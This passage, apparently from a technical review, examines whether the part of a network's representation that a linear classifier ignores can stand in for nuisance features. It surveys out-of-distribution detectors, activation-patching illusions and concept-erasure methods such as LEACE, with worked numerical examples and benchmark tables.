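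Zhu and He (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Subspace Projection of High-Dimensional Features*, computed the same ratio at an earlier fully connected layer. They expected training to bring familiar features closer to the subspace spanned by that layer's weights, and unfamiliar features to stay farther away. On three outside datasets, the ratio alone gave AUROCs of 97 to 98% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and about 93% for one trained on CIFAR-100. Zhu and He removed batch normalisation and a step that sets negative entries to zero from just before the layer, because both narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Their main results, mostly above 99%, come from a second classifier that combines four measurements and was trained on examples from one of the outside datasets.

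### ViM: an extra logit for "none of these"

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined the ignored part with the logits. Their method needs no retraining:

1. Compute h for a large sample of training images, and shift the origin so that the head's constants drop out.
2. Find the D directions along which these vectors are largest on average. They span the principal subspace.
3. For a new input, compute the residual r, the part of h outside the principal subspace.
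4. Multiply its length by a constant α to get a virtual logit, l₀ = α‖r‖. Choose α so that, over the training images, the average virtual logit equals the average of the largest real logit.
5. Add l₀ to the real logits and apply softmax. The probability of the virtual label is the score.

Suppose the real logits are 5 and 1. If l₀ is 2, the virtual label gets a probability of about 5%. If the residual becomes three times as long, l₀ is 6 and the probability rises to 73%, although the real logits have not changed. The score ranks inputs in the same order as

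α‖r‖ − ln Σₖ exp(lₖ),

which is the scaled residual minus the energy score.

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on BiT, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with four sets of unfamiliar images. The average AUROC was 78.5% for energy, 84.1% for the residual alone and 90.9% for ViM. On photographs of textures, the AUROC was 95.5% for NuSA's score and 97.7% for the residual, compared with 86.9% for the best detector that used only logits or probabilities.

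The residual was much less useful on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, where its AUROC was 76.8%. ViM came third there with 89.3%, behind a detector that used only probabilities. The average residual length was 4.65 on iNaturalist and 8.16 on the textures, so a small residual is poor evidence that an input is familiar. The advantage over energy was also smaller for a vision transformer pretrained on a larger set of images, at 96.2% against 94.9%.

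### Two subspaces with the same name

NuSA defines the ignored part by the classifier's weights, whereas ViM defines it by how the training data vary. Ben Ammar and colleagues call both "null space", but only the part defined by the weights is certain to have no effect on the logits.

The component orthogonal to the weights and the residual outside the principal subspace can even have no direction in common. Suppose h has two entries. The first records a review's sentiment and varies little, while the second records its length and varies a great deal. If the head uses only sentiment, the null space of its weights is the length direction. With D = 1, the principal subspace is also the length direction, so the residual is the sentiment entry. A detector based on this residual would flag unusually strong praise but miss a review that was unusual only in its length, because length doesn't contribute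 to the residual.

Complete neural collapse would make the two definitions agree, because the training data would then vary only within the decision subspace. But they differed in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) examined in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They computed the direction that raises all 1,000 logits equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. This direction almost coincided with that of W's smallest nonzero singular value, so moving along it barely changed the logits. Yet it aligned strongly with several directions of high variance in the training data, and most strongly with the one of highest variance. The principal subspace therefore contained a direction that had no effect on the predicted probabilities.

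*WDiscOOD* (2023) uses the training labels to split the features in another way. It whitens them, then projects them onto two subspaces, one in which the classes are farthest apart and a residual one in which they cluster closely. The score combines how far an input deviates from the training pattern in each subspace.

### NECO: the share inside the principal subspace

Ben Ammar and colleagues' method, NECO, uses the same kind of ratio as NuSA, but with a subspace that comes from the data. If P projects onto the first d principal components of the training features,

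NECO(h) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖.

A low ratio marks the input as unfamiliar. For vision transformers, the score is the ratio multiplied by the largest logit, so it also depends on the classifier's confidence.

They justify the ratio with a theorem. If the training data have collapsed and the average unfamiliar representation is orthogonal to every class mean, that average scores zero. They acknowledge that individual unfamiliar inputs may not score zero. For example, if the principal subspace is the first axis, the representations (5, 1) and (−5, 1) each score 0.98, but their average, (0, 1), is orthogonal to that axis and scores 0.

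Their 2023 comparison gives these average AUROCs:

| Network and training data | Energy | NuSA | ViM | NECO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 93.5% | 90.9% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| SwinV2, ImageNet | 73.6% | 58.7% | 77.3% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 91.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.8% | 79.4% | 76.9% | 79.4% |

NuSA nearly matched NECO on the two ResNets but did badly on SwinV2, where the highest softmax probability alone gave 78.8%. ViT-B/16 has 768 features for 1,000 classes, so its head may have no exact null space. If so, NuSA's score would be 1 for every image, and its result for ViT-B/16 in the table presumably depends on an approximation.

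### Strange images and merely new classes

Zöngür and colleagues also tested which part of h best identifies unfamiliar inputs. They divided the singular directions of W into a "decisive" group with large singular values and an "insignificant" group with small or zero ones, placing the boundary so that the two parts of h had similar average lengths. They scored the insignificant part by its average cosine similarity to the same part of the most similar training images. This score ignores length, so a long component that points in a familiar direction does not mark an input as unfamiliar.

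They applied this score to several parts of ResNet-50's representation. "Near" images come from new classes that resemble ImageNet's, and "far" images, which include textures, differ more from ImageNet's classes.

| Part of h | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---:|---:|
| All of h | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Decisive part | 70.2% | 76.3% |
| Insignificant part | 67.5% | 92.7% |
| Exact null space of W | 66.4% | 92.2% |
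| Low-variance directions of the data | 64.1% | 71.6% |
| Low-variance directions, with the softmax-invariant direction forced in | 65.7% | 90.6% |

Adding one direction that softmax ignores to the data-defined residual raised the residual's AUROC on far out-of-distribution inputs by 19 points. At least for this score, including directions that the classifier ignores matters more than including directions with little variance.

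The orthogonal component detected far images best but was poor at detecting near ones. This partly fits the view that it captures nuisance features, since it seems to reflect differences in general appearance better than the finer differences between similar classes. But far images usually differ in class as well as style, so the comparison does not isolate nuisance features.

Zöngür and colleagues suggest that the insignificant part works because the loss has little effect on it, so it behaves like the output of a random network, which can still help distinguish inputs. That can be only part of the explanation, since training changes the shared layers and W, which alters the insignificant part.

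### How these detectors compare now

Zöngür and colleagues' full method, ActSub, combines the insignificant part's score with an energy score from the decisive part, after amplifying strong activations. On the OpenOOD benchmark, it scored 84.2% for near out-of-distribution images and 97.0% for far ones. SCALE, which uses the amplification without the split, scored 81.4% and 96.5%. ViM scored 72.1% and 92.7%. Its result for near images was worse than the 76.0% from using the highest softmax probability.

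No single detector works best in every setting. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared many detectors, including ViM, NECO and the plain residual, on two types of network and four training datasets. On VGG-13, trained from scratch, energy and the largest logit did well on unfamiliar images close to the training data, while methods based on neighbours, class prototypes or distance to the decision boundary did best on more distant ones. On a fine-tuned vision transformer, the most consistent methods used gradients or a nonlinear version of the data-defined residual. ViM was among the best methods on the transformer for near and far images, but not for those in between. They also cite a medical benchmark on which ViM and the residual gave inconsistent results.

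How the network was trained may matter as much as the choice of score. *GradPCA* (2025) found that which detectors succeed depends strongly on whether the features come from a pretrained network. Almost all of the evidence comes from images, a limitation that Zöngür and colleagues acknowledge in their own work. This evidence does not establish that a large orthogonal component would identify an unfamiliar film review.

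### When evidence about the class moves out of reach

The airplane in the cat-and-dog example belongs to no known class, so any label the classifier gives it is wrong. A sketch of a dog has a correct label, although it looks unlike the training photographs. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) call the first case semantic shift, which changes the label, and the second covariate shift, which preserves it.

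Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023), in *Don't forget the nullspace!*, showed that a classifier can fail under covariate shift when data from the new domain lie in the null space (the ignored directions) of the features it learned from the source data. They demonstrated this failure in several networks on five datasets: RotatedMNIST (handwritten digits at different angles), PACS and DomainNet (objects in different visual styles), TerraIncognita (wildlife photographs from different locations) and ImageNet-R (artistic and other renditions of ImageNet classes). They also used it to help explain the behaviour of networks trained on poisoned data, which someone has tampered with.

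Yadid and colleagues summarise the result as features drifting into the final layer's null space. This drift alone doesn't change the logits, so an error can occur only if the part of the features that the final layer uses also shrinks or changes.

For example, let the three entries of h record fur texture, outline and background. The head uses only texture and predicts "dog" if its score, h₁ − 1, is positive. An ordinary dog photograph has h = (4, 4, 0) and a score of 3. A sketch of the dog has the same outline but almost no fur, so h = (0.5, 4, 0), the score is −0.5 and the head predicts "cat". The outline still identifies the dog, but the head ignores it because it lies in the null space. NuSA's score falls from 0.71 for the photograph to 0.12 for the sketch, which is a useful warning even though the ignored part has length 4 in both cases.

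A photograph of a dog against a strange background might have h = (4, 4, 10). Its NuSA score is 0.35, also well below 0.71, but the prediction is still correct. The ignored part contains a harmless nuisance here, whereas in the other case it contains evidence that the classifier needed. A detector that measures only the ignored part's share of h flags both inputs.

To address this, Idnani and colleagues projected intermediate representations onto the span of the directions that give the highest training accuracy, which consistently improved performance on new domains. The projection has to act before the final layer to affect predictions. It can stop unfamiliar variation from disturbing later layers, but it cannot restore evidence that is no longer in the retained directions. In the example, keeping only texture would still leave the sketch with a score of −0.5. The improvement therefore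 suggests that some of the removed variation was interference, but it does not show that this variation held evidence about the class.

A newly fitted classifier can use such evidence instead of deleting it, as Kirichenko and colleagues' new heads did. The last layer may not be the best place to look for this evidence, since Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, found that classifiers fitted to earlier layers often generalise better under distribution shift than those fitted to the last one.

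A penalty that shrinks the orthogonal component could make both detection and recovery harder. If it caused the network to stop encoding outlines, the sketch's representation would become (0.5, 0, 0). The head would still predict "cat", NuSA's score would be 1, the maximum, and no new head could use the outline to identify the dog.

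## How can the proxy be checked, and what can replace it?

The part of h that the classifier ignores contains different information in different networks, so anyone using it as a proxy for nuisance features should test it on their own network. The tests require the head's weights, the hidden representations, and some inputs for which people already know what should matter. Each test starts by splitting h into Ph, its projection onto the decision subspace, and the remainder r = h − Ph.

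| Check | Supports the proxy | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Train linear and nonlinear probes to predict the label from r | Neither beats guessing on new, balanced data | Either one beats guessing |
| Change a known nuisance in the input, then a known causal feature | r moves with the nuisance and hardly moves with the causal feature | r moves as much with the causal feature |
| Exchange r between examples at random and fit a new head | The exchange costs no accuracy in a new setting | Accuracy falls |
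| Repeat with other random seeds and after whitening h | The results stay about the same | The results depend on the seed or the units |

### Probing for the label

A probe can predict the label from r even when r contains only nuisance features. Suppose r contains only the director's name, and Nolan's films mostly get praise in the data. A probe can then do better than chance by using the name. Edited pairs avoid this problem because each name appears equally often with both labels. If a probe still does better than chance on them, r contains something that changes with the label, which could be a causal feature or a trace of the editing.

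Even a causal signal in r may only repeat information already in the score, as in the example with unequal noise. One can test this by comparing a probe fitted to the score and r together with one fitted to the score alone. If adding r improves the predictions, the head leaves out usable evidence.

The nonlinear probe is essential because a linear probe can miss information that remains. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* took 85 pairs of facial attributes and used LEACE to remove all linear information about one attribute in each pair from the representations of four image networks. On the data used to fit the removal, a linear probe for the removed attribute had an AUROC of exactly 50%, as the method guarantees. On new faces, linear probes averaged 54 to 55%, depending on the network, while nonlinear probes (small neural networks) averaged 86 to 90%.

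A probe for a nuisance should compare only examples that share a label, because the label alone may predict the nuisance. The same paper removed information about chest tubes from representations of X-rays. Doctors often insert these tubes to treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 89%. After the removal, probes still reached 77% among patients with the same diagnosis, where guessing gives 50%, so the representations still contained information about the tubes. Across all patients, probes reached only 80%, which could wrongly suggest that the representations revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis. In the film example, one would test separately whether r reveals Nolan's name among favourable reviews and among unfavourable ones.

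### Changing one feature at a time

When a change to the input moves h by d, the share of the change that the classifier can use is ‖Pd‖² / ‖d‖². In a two-label BERT model, this share would be about 1/768, or 0.13%, for a random change. If 99% of the change from a name swap lies in r, the classifier can use the remaining 1%, so it responds to the name more than it would to a random change of the same size.

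The comparison should use many random subspaces with the same number of dimensions as the decision subspace. The test is stricter if these subspaces are drawn from directions along which the data vary, since h may hardly vary in many of its 768 dimensions.

Shares alone can mislead, because some edits move h much further than others. Suppose that swapping "Nolan" for "Kevin" moves h by 2, with 0.1% of the squared length in the decision subspace, and swapping "dull" for "gripping" moves it by 5, with 20% in that subspace. The classifier ignores the name and uses the adjective, as it should. But r moves by 2.0 after the name swap and by 4.5 after the adjective swap, so it fails as a proxy because it responds more to the causal feature than to the nuisance.

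### Exchanging the ignored parts

Another check is to replace each text's remainder with that of a different text, chosen at random. This can't change the trained head's predictions, so the check compares two new heads, one fitted to the intact representations and the other to the exchanged ones. Both heads need balanced training data and should be tested on data from a setting where the old correlations fail. For the second head, the remainders are exchanged in the test data too.

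If the two heads are equally accurate, r held nothing that a linear head could add to the part already in use, but if the exchange lowers accuracy, r held useful evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues saw gains from new heads, which suggests that their bird classifier would fail this check. The exchange must ignore labels, because exchanging r only between texts with the same label would leave its label information intact.

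In the example with unequal noise, the exchange would not make prediction worse, although r alone predicts the label correctly 64.5% of the time. The check therefore detects evidence missing from the head's output, while a probe on r also detects duplicates of evidence that the head already uses. Both kinds of evidence matter for Fan and colleagues' penalty, which acts on r whether or not its contents are redundant.

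### Why one trained head is not enough

Suppose that two entries of h are always equal and both measure sentiment. Heads with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) then produce identical scores for each review, so no accuracy test on real reviews can tell them apart. For h = (2, 2), the part orthogonal to (1, 0) is (0, 2), which is a complete copy of the sentiment, while the part orthogonal to (0.5, 0.5) is zero. A probe on r would therefore find sentiment with the first head but not with the third. Whitening removes the disagreement here because it drops the direction along which the data never vary, which makes the three heads identical.

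Real heads on a shared representation also differ in ways that accuracy doesn't show. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) froze several pretrained networks and trained linear heads on each from different random starting weights. For each input, they moved h in small steps that raised the runner-up label's logit, within a fixed limit on distance and number of steps, and recorded how often the predicted label changed.

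With BERT representations of film reviews, the heads' accuracies were equal to two decimal places, but the share of predictions that the search could change differed by up to 33 percentage points between them. With RoBERTa, this share differed by 10 points. The largest difference, 59 points, came from a combination of film posters and plot summaries, where the heads' accuracies differed by 2 points. Some representations produced smaller differences, such as 6 points for one set of chest X-ray representations.

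Success rates can differ between heads even when their weights point in the same direction, because the search takes larger steps when the weights are longer. But Gemou and colleagues also measured the angle between each head and a max-margin classifier, and heads at larger angles generally had lower success rates. So the angles between heads are worth measuring directly, and the other checks are worth running on each head. If the whole network is retrained with a new seed, the entries of h no longer correspond between runs, so only the results of the checks can be compared.

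### Directions that only seem to matter

It may seem simpler to change h itself than to edit inputs. In activation patching, researchers run a network on one input but replace part of its hidden vector with the matching part from another input. To patch along a single direction v of length 1, they change the vector h to

h + (v · h′ − v · h) v,

where h′ comes from the other input. If the output changes as it would for the other input, v appears to carry the feature in which the inputs differ.

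*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this inference can fail. In its toy network, an input x produces the hidden vector h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output doesn't depend on the first entry, and the second is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third entry unchanged. For x = 1 and a source input of 5, the patched vector is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, the same output that replacing the third entry would give. Along this direction, the two inputs differ only because of the first entry, which the output ignores. The patch uses that difference to change the second entry, which is normally inactive but affects the output.

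Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that first mentions Mary and John together and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary", and it uses the order of the two names to predict this. They used gradient descent to find a direction in one layer's 3,072 neurons that would make the model favour the wrong name when patched. The weights applied to these neurons' activations have a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions.

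| What they patched | Reduction in the logit gap between the right and wrong names |
|---|---:|
| The direction they found | 46.7% |
| Its part outside the null space | 13.5% |
| Its part inside the null space | 0% |
| All the neurons in the layer | −8% |

Patching the whole layer slightly helped the model choose the right name, so the layer doesn't normally carry the signal that the single direction seemed to control. The patch also pushed the layer's output outside its usual range.

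Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that genuine directions would also fail a test that removes the null-space part. In the toy network, the genuine direction is (0, 0, 1). Its part outside the null space is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that part moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the way to 5.

This calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, the output reaches 5, but it also reaches 5 for the illusory direction, because only one direction affects this network's output. Without rescaling, the output reaches 2.6 for the illusory direction, which therefore looks better than the genuine one. So the test can't expose the illusion in the toy network with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial there, since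 rotating the hidden layer lets the illusory direction take over the genuine one's role.

Wu and colleagues also argue that a faithful representation of a feature will normally have a part that the next layer ignores, because inputs usually vary along directions that layer ignores. This argument is relevant to the proxy too. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this task, so one that consistently closes half the gap is significant. The more convincing evidence is that patching the whole layer had no such effect.

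The problem can arise without a null space. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) proved that if a direction separates the inputs clearly enough, an invertible linear change of coordinates can link it to any direction that steers the output. In the language model Pythia-1b, they found coordinates in which patching the gender of a sentence's subject changed whether the model preferred a singular or a plural verb. English has no rule linking a subject's gender to the number of its verb, and nothing suggests that the model had learned one.

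Their second case, a supposed "carry the one" feature in Llama 3.1 8B, looks more plausible because patching it changed the tens digit as expected when the model added two-digit numbers. But when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two-dimensional subspace that contained the feature, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.1%. The model therefore hardly needs the subspace for addition, although other components may have compensated for its loss.

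The same mistake can happen with a linear head. Suppose the weights are (1, 0), and the second entry of h is 1 if a review mentions Nolan and −1 if it doesn't. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 from a review with h = (0, 1) into one with h = (0, −1) produces (1, 0), which raises the score from 0 to 1. The name then appears to affect the score, even though the head ignores the entry that encodes it. Replacing the name in the text would change only that entry and leave the score at 0, which is why the checks above start from edited inputs.

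### Dividing out what a classifier already uses

If the checks fail, one can still look for features that complement a classifier's by using a different definition of orthogonality. In *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) call two sets of features, z₁ and z₂, orthogonal if the pair and the input x determine each other, and if z₁ and z₂ are independent among inputs with the same label. Among favourable reviews, for instance, knowing the director's name should not help predict the wording.

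Independence lets us split the evidence for label i over label j into two factors:

p(x | i) / p(x | j) = [p(z₁ | i) / p(z₁ | j)] × [p(z₂ | i) / p(z₂ | j)].

By Bayes' rule, each of these ratios equals the odds that the best classifier for those features would give, divided by the odds of the labels before seeing any input. Let F(i) be the probability of label i from a full classifier that uses all of x, and G(i) the probability from a classifier that uses only z₁. Dividing one by the other leaves the contribution of z₂:

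p(i | z₂) = p(i) F(i) / G(i) ÷ Σⱼ p(j) F(j) / G(j).

Suppose that the labels are equally common and that a classifier using only the director's name gives a review a 90% chance of being favourable. The full classifier, which also uses the wording, gives 60%. The ratios F/G are 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 for "favourable" and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for "unfavourable". Rescaled to sum to 1, they imply a 14% chance of a favourable review from the wording alone, which the director's name raised to 60%.

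This definition doesn't depend on the units of h. In the example with unequal noise, r still predicts the label, but dividing the best classifier out of the full one leaves a probability of 50% for every review, because the best classifier already uses all the evidence.

The method needs one classifier that uses only the features to be divided out and a full classifier that uses all the features. Xu and colleagues warn that ordinary training may not produce a full classifier, because networks tend to rely on the simplest features. If the full classifier never learned to use a causal feature, that feature can't appear in the result.

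They applied the method to three problems, including style transfer, in which a network converts images from one group into another. In one dataset, most images in one group showed red digits on green, and most in the other showed blue digits on brown. The aim was to change only the digit's colour. CycleGAN, a standard style-transfer network, preserved the background in 14.3% of images. Adding the complementary classifier raised this to 100%, and success in changing the digit's colour rose from 90.2% to 94.9%. For photographs of faces, the aim was to change features associated with gender but not hair colour, and preservation of hair colour rose from 16.8% to 57.4%.

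These results used a training set in which only the intended feature differed between the groups. When Xu and colleagues instead trained the first classifier on data from several environments, they preserved the background in 91 to 98% of images and the hair colour in 43 to 57%.

In domain adaptation, a classifier trained on images from one source must work on images from another, without labels from the second source. Standard methods make the two sources' representations similar, which works badly if some labels are more common in one source than in the other. Dividing out the label's contribution improved accuracy in all seven tests, by 0.3 to 9 percentage points.

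Dividing out a classifier that used only gender or age reduced the difference in error rates between groups, which was the measure of fairness. On a German credit dataset, the difference fell from 0.33 to 0.18, while accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.4%. On the Adult census dataset, the difference fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and accuracy fell by 2.9 points. A competing method reached 0.09 on Adult with almost no loss of accuracy, but it required training a new model, whereas the division works on an existing one.

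### Removing a nuisance that someone has labelled

Least-squares concept erasure, or *LEACE*, needs examples labelled with the nuisance, such as whether each review mentions Nolan. It makes the average representation the same with and without the nuisance, so that no linear classifier can detect it. Among all linear maps that achieve this, with a constant added if needed, LEACE changes the representations least in mean squared distance. It whitens h, removes the directions that covary with the nuisance, and undoes the whitening:

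h′ = h − A⁺QA(h − μ).

Here A is the whitening matrix, μ is the average of h, and Q is the perpendicular projection onto the whitened covariances between h and the nuisance labels. For a nuisance with two values, with c as its covariance with h and Σ as the covariance matrix of h, this becomes

h′ = h − c (cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c),

if Σ has an inverse. The formula measures the nuisance with a filter, Σ⁻¹c, and subtracts it along its pattern, c.

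In the example with unequal noise, LEACE would remove sentiment by subtracting along (1, 1). This cancels the entire difference between the class averages, whereas the orthogonal component keeps part of it.

The researchers removed linear information about gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the head raised accuracy to 78.1% but also widened the gap to 0.158. Removing linear information about a nuisance feature doesn't guarantee that a new head will perform equally well for both groups.

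They also removed information about parts of speech from every layer of language models. This raised LLaMA 7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same dimension did not change it. SAL, an earlier method that uses a perpendicular projection, raised the loss to 3.24. Someone using only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech, because that projection also damaged other features.

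If the nuisance is associated with the label, LEACE can weaken the label's signal. SPLINCE, the method of Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, adds a condition to prevent this. Its projection P* must map the covariance between h and the nuisance to zero, and leave the covariance between h and the label unchanged. For centred data, the least disruptive solution is

P* = A⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀA.

The columns of U span all directions perpendicular to the whitened nuisance covariance. The columns of V span the whitened label covariance and all directions perpendicular to both covariances. The method needs labels for both the task and the nuisance, and it has no solution if the two covariances point in the same direction.

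Suppose the whitened representation (h₁, h₂) has covariance (1, 0) with the nuisance and (1, 1) with the label. LEACE turns it into (0, h₂), which changes its covariance with the label to (0, 1). SPLINCE turns it into (h₂, h₂), which keeps that covariance at (1, 1). Both results depend only on h₂, so a new head trained without regularisation would make the same predictions from either. SPLINCE can help when the old head stays in place, as it usually does in language models, or when the new head is trained with a penalty on large weights. In the paper's experiments, SPLINCE improved fairness on a highly imbalanced version of the profession task and removed stereotypes from language models while preserving related facts.

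### When the nuisance and the label go together

Neither LEACE nor SPLINCE removes all linear information about a nuisance among examples with the same label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that they can't if the nuisance is associated with the label and h still separates the label's averages. Let q be the share of examples with label 1, ρ₁ and ρ₀ the shares with the nuisance within each label, and μ₁ and μ₀ the average representations. Then

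Cov(h, z) = C + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where z marks the nuisance and C is the average of its covariances with h within the labels. Erasure makes the left side zero. Since the last term is not zero, C must be nonzero to cancel it. In the film example, making Nolan's name undetectable overall would force h to encode it among favourable reviews, unfavourable ones, or both.

The paper proposes a variant, TC-LEACE, that instead removes the nuisance's covariance within each label, so h can still reveal as much about the name as the sentiment does. The table gives AUROCs for the chest X-rays, based on representations from RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on such images.

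| What the classifier predicts | Original h | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 90.7% | 73.1% | 86.5% |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear classifier | 91.8% | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 87.0% | 77.1% | 76.7% |

LEACE reduced the linear classifier's accuracy much more than TC-LEACE did and hid the chest tube no better. TC-LEACE needs examples of every combination of nuisance and label, but only 170 of the 19,237 X-rays showed a tube without pneumothorax. On the facial attributes, TC-LEACE helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly associated. The nuisance could still be detected with nonlinear probes after either method.

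### Learning the split

*H-SPLID* (2025) learns separate spaces for relevant and irrelevant features instead of relying on the part of the representation that a trained linear classifier leaves unused. But the training signal still has to define which features are relevant. If that signal comes only from the labels, a director's name that predicts praise counts as relevant.

Causal trimming, another 2025 method, uses augmentations, which are altered copies of an input, to find directions to remove. It relies on people to choose alterations that change nuisances but not causal features. If they do, the copies differ only in nuisances, including any that the classifier uses, which the orthogonal component would miss. The method cannot detect a nuisance that stays the same in every copy. For example, swapping directors' names in reviews would not reveal that a classifier relies on review length.
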